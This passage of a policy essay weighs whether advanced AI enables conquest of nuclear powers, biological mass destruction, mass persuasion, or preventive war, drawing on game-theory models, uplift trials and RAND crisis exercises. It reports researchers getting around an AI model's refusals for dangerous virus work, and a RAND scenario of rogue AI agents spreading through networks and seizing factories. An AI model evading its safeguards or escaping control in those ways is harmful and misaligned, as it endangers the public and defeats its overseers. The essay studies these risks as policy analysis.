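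Edward Geist and Alvin Moon look for limits of this kind in a 2025 RAND working paper, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*. As well as physics, they consider computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the size of the problem. Sometimes the number of possibilities grows so fast that checking them all becomes impractical. Ten places can be visited in about 3.6 million orders, and twenty in about 2.4 quintillion. Fearon reports that in an earlier book Geist applied complexity theory to the problem of combining the sensor data needed for a disarming strike, and concluded that no computer, however good, could do it well enough.

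Critics doubt that results from complexity theory matter much for AI in practice. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on an internet forum, objects that these results mostly concern methods guaranteed to solve every case of a problem. Delivery companies plan good routes every day without finding the best possible one. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that an AI can make up for the difficulty of a problem with extra resources, and that a small advantage in intelligence can bring a much larger advantage in results. However, a nearly perfect solution is good enough for a delivery route but may not be for a disarming strike, since an attacker that misses 1 per cent of the enemy's warheads could lose a city. Still, the attacker has to find only one country's weapons on one particular day, and no theorem about the general problem can guarantee that those weapons are safe.

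Fearon's last limit is the difficulty of getting large numbers of people to work together. Putting even a superb AI-designed drone swarm into service would take thousands of small decisions by people who disagree and who each know things the others do not. Fearon cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can always satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions, so AI cannot find one that does. But one of Arrow's conditions is that no single person dictates the outcome, so the theorem is no obstacle to a dictatorship. A dictator still has the problem of officials who hide bad news, though automation might reduce the number of people whose cooperation he needs.

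Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone can say in advance what superintelligence could not do. They point out that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. They suggest that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. If so, nobody can reliably estimate how likely Fearon is to be wrong. That uncertainty is a good reason to be careful about building superintelligence, but it gives a government little reason to expect conquest to work. A government that attacked a nuclear power would risk its own cities by relying on a capability it could neither test nor understand.

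### Countries without nuclear weapons

Nine countries have nuclear weapons, and Fearon accepts that AI could help an attacker take territory from the more than 180 that do not. His example is Azerbaijan, which adopted drones early and used them to help conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. He says that similar successes with AI would be "nothing particularly new in the history of military technology". That is fair as history, but such conquests still do serious harm. More than 100,000 people, nearly all of Nagorno-Karabakh's ethnic Armenians, fled the region in September 2023.

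Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders once both sides had it, because attackers must cross open ground, where improved sensors and weapons could find and hit them. A country facing an enemy with much better AI would not have that advantage.

Nuclear-armed countries can lose territory if it is not vital to them. In August 2024 Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, seized part of Russia's Kursk region, and Russia spent months driving the Ukrainian troops out with conventional forces. An attacker with powerful AI might try to take a nuclear-armed country piece by piece, so that no single loss was worth a nuclear war. Karl Mueller, writing about attacks on AI facilities in Kreps and colleagues, is certain that some attacks would be too limited or ambiguous to draw a nuclear response, but says neither side is likely to know exactly where the threshold is. This uncertainty gives the victim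 some protection, because an attacker that crossed the threshold could start a nuclear war.

Many countries without nuclear weapons rely on an ally that has them. The United States has promised to defend Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies. In Fearon's auction, the protector has to bid on another country's behalf. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris. France went on to build up its own nuclear forces rather than rely on American protection. Better AI would make de Gaulle's question more pressing if it allowed an attacker to overrun an ally quickly with conventional forces, because the protector would have to choose between accepting the loss and threatening nuclear war.

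A protector can make its promise more believable by stationing troops in the ally's territory, so that an attacker would have to kill them, or by making public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. Mueller argues that very precise red lines have a drawback because an enemy can safely go right up to them. He also notes that American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out such threats over the past decade.

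Taiwan is more exposed than most US allies because it has neither nuclear weapons nor a formal American promise to fight for it. Fearon thinks that if China were the first to have much better AI targeting, it could disable US forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on the island. The United States might then be unable to save Taiwan, even if it were itself quite safe from conquest.

If AI weakens other defenses and nuclear weapons remain the only dependable protection against a much stronger enemy, more countries will want them.

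### Leaders who never retaliate

Fearon concedes that his argument could fail in only one case, if one side gained effective mind control before the other. If AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, he is "not sure what could be done", though he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the country's top five problems by then. He says the same of generals whom an AI had turned without their knowledge.

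This concession may matter more than Fearon allows. An attacker could prevent retaliation without the kind of mass persuasion he finds fanciful. In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Blackmail or a convincing false report might be enough to make a leader hesitate, so mind control would not be necessary. But delay alone would not remove the threat of retaliation, because the weapons would still be there when the leader, or a successor, realised what had happened.

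It is unclear how well AI could manipulate a particular leader. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kobi Hackenburg and others, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, but an AI could out-argue an expert and still be unable to control a president. *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that individual neurons can behave chaotically, so that tiny differences grow into large ones. If whole brains did so too, nobody could predict exactly how a leader would respond to a threat. Blackmail does not require an exact prediction, but an attacker that expected nuclear retaliation if the blackmail failed would need to be very sure it would work.

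## The view that mass destruction is a greater danger than conquest

Even if nuclear weapons deter invasion, an attacker could use AI to kill much of a country's population or turn its people against each other. Fearon, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues, thinks AI's most worrying effects on national security will be of this kind. He expects AI to speed up "the democratization of WMDs and mass subversion", in which small groups and even individuals gain access to weapons of mass destruction (WMDs) and better ways of spreading distrust. Hendrycks and colleagues also fear terrorists with such weapons. Amodei considers biological attack a serious risk but is probably much more worried about the use of AI to seize power.

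### Why destruction is easier

A conqueror has to defeat the defenders and then hold the territory. In 2003 the United States and its allies took Baghdad in about three weeks, but American troops spent most of the next eight years fighting insurgents in Iraq. An occupier needs local people to run the power stations and obey orders, and it has to guard its gains against rival states as well as the population. An attacker that only wants to destroy doesn't have to do any of this, and it doesn't have to be stronger than its victim. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had no realistic prospect of governing Japan, but in 1995 it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and injuring thousands.

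Mass destruction may also require less advanced AI than conquest. Conquest by Aschenbrenner's route requires a large lead over every rival, which at most one country could have at a time. An AI model doesn't need to be the most advanced to help someone make a known weapon, and it can still help after better models appear. The number of people who could misuse AI therefore grows as the technology spreads.

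But the danger depends on intent as well as ease. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) uses a formula in which risk is threat multiplied by vulnerability and by consequence, where threat includes intent. By that formula, an easy attack that nobody wants to make carries no risk. A government usually has little to gain from ruining a neighbour, whereas conquest would bring it territory and industry. The case for fearing mass destruction more than conquest is therefore strongest when the attackers are terrorists who want mass death for its own sake.

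### How defence falls behind

Biological attack is the main example because a contagious disease spreads without further effort by the attacker. Fearon suggests that the difficulty of making and delivering an agent on an industrial scale has helped to hold terrorists back, and that working at this scale also makes them easier to detect. A contagious agent would remove that obstacle. He also quotes a recent review that found experts "divided" on whether anyone could design an effective pandemic pathogen.

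A disease spreads without any organisation, but responding to it requires health authorities to notice the outbreak, find a vaccine or treatment, manufacture it and get it to millions of people. Amodei expects much of the damage to come before they can do this. Covid-19 supports his view. The first vaccines were ready in record time, within a year of the virus's discovery, but by then the disease had killed more than 1.5 million people by official counts. AI might cut the time it takes to design a vaccine to almost nothing, but people would still have to test it and produce the doses.

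Hendrycks and colleagues conclude from this that, as a general rule, governments should let a technology spread if it mainly helps defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. They put AI that can engineer weapons of mass destruction in the second group. They want states to track advanced AI chips, protect the files that contain the most capable models and encourage companies to block malicious use.

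Some defences could be in place before an attack. Amodei mentions air purification and better protective equipment, which would work against many diseases, including unknown ones. Governments have begun to pay for biological defence. Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*.

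### What has held states back

States have the laboratories and trained staff that terrorists lack, yet they have very rarely used biological weapons in war. Fearon is "slightly less concerned" about states than about individuals, small groups and laboratory accidents. He attributes states' restraint to fear of retaliation, international arms control and the difficulty of keeping their own people from getting sick. Biological weapons are also of little use on a battlefield, because a disease takes days to act and may spread beyond the target area. When Japan spread disease in China in 1942, more than 1,700 of its own soldiers died after entering the contaminated area, by one account.

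Fearon admits that scholars disagree about why states have used these weapons so little, even though some invested heavily in research. That makes it hard to predict how much restraint would remain if AI removed one of the reasons for it.

AI might reduce the danger to the attacker's own population by helping the attacker develop a pathogen that affects only certain people, or a vaccine before the attack. Amodei thinks attacks aimed at people of a particular ancestry may become possible, while Fearon expects human genetic variation and the complexity of immune systems to make this hard. A government that relied on a vaccine would have to vaccinate millions of its people without foreign intelligence agencies guessing why, and the pathogen might later mutate so that the vaccine no longer worked.

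AI might also make retaliation less likely by hiding who was responsible. In a report listed by Homeland Security Newswire, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American policy group, warns that AI could design agents that existing methods cannot trace to their source. The commission adds that AI can also help investigators. An attacker would still have to trust everyone involved to keep the secret for years, since a defector could reveal as much as a laboratory test could. If the victim had nuclear weapons, a single leak could be disastrous for the attacker.

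A state might be more willing to use a disease as a weapon if AI could forecast its spread. But nobody could test the forecast under real conditions beforehand, just as nobody could test a disarming nuclear strike.

These restraints apply mainly to use, and despite the Biological Weapons Convention, they have not stopped every government from developing the weapons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a 2026 US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and warns that access to leading AI models could speed these up. In September 2026 the company reported five cases in which researchers in unnamed countries tried to use its Claude models for potentially dangerous work with viruses or toxins, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*. Some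 of the researchers got around the model's restrictions after it had refused. Such requests appear to have come from state laboratories, according to a New York Times analysis summarised in Enikos' *Φόβοι για νέα κούρσα βιολογικών όπλων με Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*.

None of this proves that a weapons programme was behind the requests, because legitimate laboratories do similar experiments to prepare for pandemics. But it does suggest that AI may first help people who already have expertise. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the Guardian, as reported by Digi24, that in such cases AI amplifies existing expertise and does not remove the need for it. A policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) concludes that governments may be able to stop a lone attacker by cutting off information and materials, but must rely mostly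 on deterrence against a state.

### What trials have found

AI does very well on written tests of biology. OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, beat 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether such knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory, a randomised trial.

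The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual biological safety filters switched off. Participants worked alone on five tasks that stood in for parts of the process of making a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The judges did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks.

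| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Average forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

The two groups did about equally badly. In the AI group, 68.8 per cent completed one of the core tasks, against 55.3 per cent of the other group, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average, with more of its members completing 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

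The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but weak evidence against a moderate one. So few people succeeded that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also did not require participants to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or complete the whole process from start to finish. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that leading models could do.

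The result may already be out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the AI in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. For one task, they found that only 29 people in the AI group had used a plan that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The original analysis had suggested that 56 had planned correctly and that most of them had then failed in the lab. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes. These findings weaken the reassuring idea that a lack of hands-on skill was the main obstacle. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), colleagues of Rodriguez, also argue against relying on inexperience as a safeguard in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*.

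Beginners gain much more from AI when the work is on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biosecurity tasks. In November 2026 the AI company Reflection tested whether its Beam model gave novices more help than Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in planning how to make a dangerous virus. The trial involved no laboratory work. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model offers material help, but says that the sample was small, one participant's result was far from the rest, and the findings were not statistically significant. A trial this small could easily miss a real effect. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

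Trials of novices cannot show how much AI would help a state programme. Trained scientists ask better questions and are more likely to notice a wrong answer, so they may gain from AI that would only confuse a beginner. For this reason, the forum post *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses* argues that AI's help to experts matters more than its help to novices and will come first.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

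Anthropic tries to judge both kinds of help using two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could do the work of the rare experts a team needs to develop a new weapon.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. It called the decision on the higher threshold "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". In November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher threshold either. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees, but doubts that such tests would give warning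 of a sudden jump in ability.

Anthropic is judging its own products, and it changed the wording of the higher threshold, CB-2, during the year. The earlier version covered help to moderately resourced teams with expert support, while the new one requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to meet. The threshold is also an imperfect guide to the danger from states, because a government that already employs such specialists could still save years of work with a model that falls short of it.

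The lower threshold may be consistent with the trial of novices. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 showed models "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial's plausible range includes a doubling but not a tripling, so the two findings are compatible if the true effect was at the low end of Anthropic's estimate. Later models may well help more.

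### People who could and people who would

Few people have both the skill and the desire to cause mass death. Amodei suggests that people with the skill may even be less likely to have the desire, since someone capable of making a biological weapon probably has a doctorate, a disciplined character and a promising career to lose. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who sent bombs through the post for nearly two decades, was an exception. Amodei fears that AI would give the skill to people who already want to cause mass death.

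He thinks the best objection to his argument is that such people may not choose this weapon even if they can make it. It could infect them, it is hard to aim at particular victims, and making it would take months of patience, which most disturbed people lack. He answers that some terrorists are very patient, and that even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once". Fearon similarly argues that if everyone could make and release a deadly, highly infectious pathogen, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try.

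Arithmetic supports this view up to a point. If 1,000 people a year made a serious attempt and each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year would be about 10 per cent. If AI made each attempt five times as likely to succeed, it would be about 39 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the true number of serious attempts may be far smaller. Each attacker would also need materials, a place to work and an AI model that did not refuse to help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to suppose that a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

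Amodei thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he expects the risk to build over several years and across millions of people. Some people have already tried to use AI for such purposes. In 2025, Indian police investigated an alleged plot in which a doctor and others had asked chatbots about making a toxin, though Digi24 says it is unclear whether the answers helped them.

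Few governments could run a biological weapons programme, so they would make far fewer attempts than individuals would. Each attempt would be much more likely to produce a working weapon, but a government would also have much more to lose by using it.

### Distrust and persuasion

An attacker could also use propaganda to damage a country more easily than to control it, because control requires making most people believe the same thing, while damage only requires making them stop believing each other. Fearon doubts that AI could convert whole populations, but expects it to bring "even more skepticism and division". He says social media have already produced dozens of separate accounts of reality in democratic countries.

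AI is persuasive in experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Kobi Hackenburg and others found that AI was more persuasive than expert human persuaders in written conversations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that earlier studies had found shifts of 10 percentage points or more in people's attitudes. In its own experiments, conversations with AI also had sizeable effects on political behaviour.

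A shift of 10 points would decide many elections, so a foreign power might gain substantial influence without converting a large majority. But the participants in these experiments had agreed to talk to an AI, whereas people outside the laboratory can ignore it or hear from the other side. Most studies have also dealt with public policy and used American or British participants, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). The paper reports mixed results on whether tailoring a message to the listener helps, and cites a large 2025 study by Hackenburg and others that found including many facts mattered much more.

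That is some evidence against Amodei's fear of personalised propaganda, but it is not a direct test. A short conversation with a stranger may reveal little about how persuasive an AI agent could be after knowing someone for years. An attacker would also have to keep rival persuaders away from its audience. If several governments and parties used equally persuasive AI, they might persuade people of different things, and the result would be closer to the division Fearon describes than to the brainwashing Amodei fears.

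Distrust could also make a biological attack worse. People who had stopped believing their health authorities would be slower to accept a vaccine, and an attacker could encourage their doubts before the outbreak began.

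## The view that fear of a rival's AI is the greater danger

A war over AI could begin before any country has AI good enough to conquer or destroy another, perhaps just because one government expects a rival to have it soon. Karl Mueller argues in his chapter in Kreps and colleagues that the real pace of AI progress matters less for peace than what leaders believe about it. Even if Fearon is right that no AI could disarm a nuclear power, a government that believes otherwise could still attack.

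Mueller considers preventive attack, launched for fear of being weaker later, the most relevant path from an AI race to war. He uses the term broadly, to include firing missiles at data centres, chip factories or power stations, tampering with AI models, and assassinating researchers. In a pre-emptive attack, the attacker believes its enemy is about to attack and tries to strike first. Mueller notes that pre-emption may be legal, which gives a government planning a preventive attack a reason to call it pre-emption.

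Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a case of strategic desperation leading to a disastrous war. Japan's leaders knew that the American economy was several times larger than theirs, but the United States had cut off their oil and they expected to get weaker every month. He finds it plausible that China's leaders would feel similarly if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI. The country in front might also attack to preserve its lead.

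### Why a weakening state might attack

War is expensive, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should be able to find a deal that both prefer to fighting. Fearon explained in a 1995 article why they may fail. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival well, but nothing will force it to keep the promise once it is strong, so the rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this the commitment problem.

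In an example with invented numbers, two states are dividing a prize, such as influence over a region, that is worth 1 in each period. Each state values each period 0.9 times as much as the one before, so holding the whole prize for ever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The declining state would win a war now with probability 0.6, but from the next period on its chance would be 0.2, because its rival is about to get much better AI. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize for good, and each side loses 0.1 a period from the fighting. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 a period, which is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5 in total.

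If it keeps the peace, the most it can get in the current period is the whole prize, or 1. After that, the rival could get 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 a period by fighting and will not settle for less, so at most 0.3 is left for the declining state. Peace is therefore worth at most:

1 + 0.9 × 0.3/0.1 = 3.7

Since 5 is more than 3.7, the declining state attacks. Yet both sides would do better under a deal in which the rival gave up the whole prize now and half of it in every later period. The declining state would get 5.5 instead of 5, and the rival would get 4.5 instead of the 3 it can expect from a war. The deal fails only because the declining state cannot trust its rival to keep sharing.

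Small changes to the numbers can remove the reason to attack:

| Change to the example | Value of fighting now | Most that peace could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3.7 |
| The later chance of winning is 0.4 instead of 0.2 | 5 | 5.5 |
| The shift has only a 50 per cent chance of happening | 5 | 5.5 |
| The fall from 0.6 to 0.2 takes four periods, in equal steps | 5 | 5.4 |
| War costs each side 0.2 a period instead of 0.1 | 4 | 4.6 |

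With the other numbers unchanged, the declining state is sure to attack only if it expects its later chance of winning to be below about 0.34, or if it thinks the shift to 0.2 is more than about 64 per cent likely. Otherwise, peace is possible, though the rival has to offer good enough terms.

An intelligence explosion would be especially dangerous because the shift in power could be large and sudden. But the 0.2 is only the declining state's forecast. If that forecast is wrong and the rival's AI proves to have little military use, the state will have started a war for nothing. This is why Mueller advises a country that leads the race not to oversell what AGI could do in war. He admits that the US government has little control over this, since AI companies attract investment by overselling AGI.

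Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might help countries make binding commitments, which would solve the problem. But that AI won't exist yet when the declining state has to decide whether to attack.

### Not knowing who is ahead

The example assumes that both sides know the odds. In her chapter of the same volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period will be before AGI arrives, when they won't know the odds. Governments can count a rival's missiles, but progress in AI is mostly hidden in code, data and privately owned computers. She expects this to worsen the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, because they cannot tell defence from preparation for an attack. Her precedent is the early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's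 intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

Even a government with good spies might misjudge the balance of power, and both sides could then go to war expecting to win. Rendall and colleagues point out that existing tests of AI are imprecise and often wrong, so rivals may draw different conclusions about who is stronger. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already hacked its systems.

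Kreps concludes that it may be safer to develop AGI quickly, provided that governments can follow each other's progress. She thinks AGI could then help leaders simulate a crisis and see how an opponent would interpret their next move. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, takes nearly the opposite view in his chapter. He argues that the Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and strategic thinking, whereas AI could transform the situation within weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was close to neutralising its nuclear weapons might feel an overwhelming need to strike first, even with incomplete information.

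Brundage has the stronger argument about speed, because a sudden shift in power leaves less time for bargaining than a gradual one. Kreps is probably right that ignorance is dangerous, but her remedy depends on states disclosing their progress, which a race makes less likely. She acknowledges that a state that does this could lose out to one that hides its progress. She also assumed, in 2025, that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect it within a decade, so the period of uncertainty may be short even if no one hurries.

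### The "suicide region"

Fear of coming second could also lead a government to release dangerous AI of its own. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which the finance researcher David Tan first circulated in December 2025, models two states racing to deploy AGI. Each state decides only whether to deploy first or let the other do so, and they never attack each other. The first to deploy takes the whole prize if the AGI is safe, but an unsafe AGI causes a catastrophe that harms both states equally.

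Let V be the value of safe AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the damage that a catastrophe would do to each state, and I the cost of deployment. The two states can expect:

- First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is. But deploying is worthwhile in its own right only if πV is greater than I + (1 − π)D. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region" because a state there deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

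Suppose that V is 100, π is 0.5, D is 1,000 and I is 10. The first state expects to lose 460 and the second 500. Both would be better off if neither deployed, but each would rather be first than second. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, they would expect to lose 4,960 and 5,000, and going first would still be better by 40.

This result depends on the assumption that a catastrophe harms the second state as much as the first. If the second state suffered only half the damage, it would expect to lose 250 instead of 500, and each state would rather wait. The states hurry because the winner takes the whole prize, but with these numbers the loser would need to receive about 49.5 per cent of it before the suicide region disappeared.

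Tan also assumes that the race is already under way, so each state compares going first only with coming second, not with nobody deploying. He contrasts his model with a 2025 RAND study by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, whose analysis starts before a race has begun. In that study, restraint can be stable if the danger from unsafe AGI is greater than the advantage of reaching AGI first. The suicide region is therefore a stronger reason to expect trouble late in a race than to think that a race is inevitable.

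If the model is right, a government cannot rely on its rival's fear of disaster to hold the rival back. A government that accepted this might consider a preventive attack to destroy the rival's programme before the rival deploys anything, an option the model does not include.

Tan's analysis also poses a problem for Kreps's argument. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm a race while both states are far from AGI, since each can see that it has time. But near the end, the slower state would learn from the same monitoring that it was about to lose. Tan predicts that it would then rush out an unsafe system, though it might attack instead.

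### Why leaders might hold back

Rendall and colleagues take the danger of preventive war seriously but give three reasons to doubt it will happen. Leaders have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not work, because nobody knows whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI programme. And the two leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless, citing a 2025 RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of preventive attack.

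The first reason will weaken if AI keeps improving, because leaders who have seen AI transform their own armies and economies are less likely to dismiss it. The second is stronger than it may appear, because a missile can destroy a data centre, but copies of the model may exist elsewhere and the researchers will still know how they built it. If an attack delayed the rival by only a few months, the attacker would have the same fear as before, and the rival would be more hostile.

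The danger of attacking a nuclear power seems to be the best reason of the three. In the worked example, raising the cost of war from 0.1 to 0.2 a period was enough to make peace possible, and the cost of a nuclear war would be far higher. But Rendall and colleagues add that a state might still risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

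Mueller is fairly optimistic that deterrence would hold. He argues that fear alone does not cause a war, because leaders also have to decide that attacking is a good idea, and they are usually unwilling to take large risks knowingly. Wars between states have been rare in the past 80 years despite plenty of hostility. In July 2025, he and three colleagues published the article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

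China might not want to attack. Mueller suggests that its leaders could let the Americans reach AGI first, steal or copy the results, and then try to use them better. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they think American writers and companies have done the most to promote that idea. Even Washington has not always acted as if it were in a race, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. The two governments could still end up in a race, because each would have to respond if it believed the other was racing.

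These reasons against attacking are strongest for a large, open attack. Sabotage or a small cyberattack would be cheaper and easier to deny, and so more tempting. Mueller warns that a small conflict can turn into a big one. Taiwan is an obvious place for that to happen, because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it as its territory. An AI race would give the United States and China another reason to fight over the island.

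### Mistakes in a crisis

AI could also contribute to a war that neither side had planned. Brundage describes a "flash war", in which each side's automated systems would respond to the other's so quickly that people could not understand what was happening in time to stop it. He compares this to the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis. They also worry that a weaker nuclear power that was losing ground might let AI decide when to launch, and note a Soviet precedent, the "dead hand" system for automating launch decisions.

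A recent case shows how AI can mislead a military without controlling any weapons. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN on 18 September, describes an incident that spring, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated in the US military, warning that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

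According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which retells CNN's account, a Special Operations Command analyst gave a chatbot classified intercepts and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into an intelligence report.

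Four people familiar with the incident told CNN that US forces had moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials looked at the intelligence more closely and found the mistake. CNN could not establish what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

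One of the sources said the report "almost started a war", but this may be an exaggeration. For a war to start, China would have had to respond to the boarding with force, and then one side would have had to escalate. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. In a close precedent from 1993, the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. An inspection found none, and China was furious, but there was no war.

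The *Yinhe* dispute lasted for weeks, which gave diplomats time to arrange the inspection at a Saudi port. In 2026, American aircraft took off before anyone had properly checked the report. According to The Indian Express, some intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and one source said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

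The incident involved fear of nuclear weapons, not of a rival's AI. A false report that China was about to achieve superintelligence could be harder to correct, because there would be no cargo to inspect.

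## How strategists test these scenarios

Near misses like that one are rare, so researchers usually have to invent a crisis to study how a government would react to a rival's powerful AI. They run crisis exercises with officials, write scenarios, have language models play the leaders, or look for comparable cases in history. They also use game-theory models and study physical limits, but neither method shows how frightened, badly informed people would behave.

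### The "Day After AGI" exercises

RAND has run hundreds of games about advanced AI, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. RAND first used the games' format, "The Day After", to study nuclear proliferation, as its *Strategic Information Warfare* explains. Rich Girven of RAND says the aim is preparedness, not prediction.

A game lasts two hours and requires no preparation. Ten to 16 people play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in an emergency, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they discuss what the president should do. In a second turn, the crisis has usually got worse, and they discuss it again. RAND analysts then review the notes to find which judgements the decisions depended on.

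*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a crisis scenario that four groups played over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack of unknown origin has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control are responsible. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

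In the first turn, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prevent a Chinese move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they needed China's help immediately to lock down networks. They could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, so they also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and protecting military communications. They favoured more aggressive responses because they didn't know whether more attacks were coming.

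In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the rogue AI. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but they did not know what would work. All four also wanted a back channel to Beijing. Two groups discussed what to tell the public but could not agree on whether to encourage citizens to destroy dangerous machines themselves.

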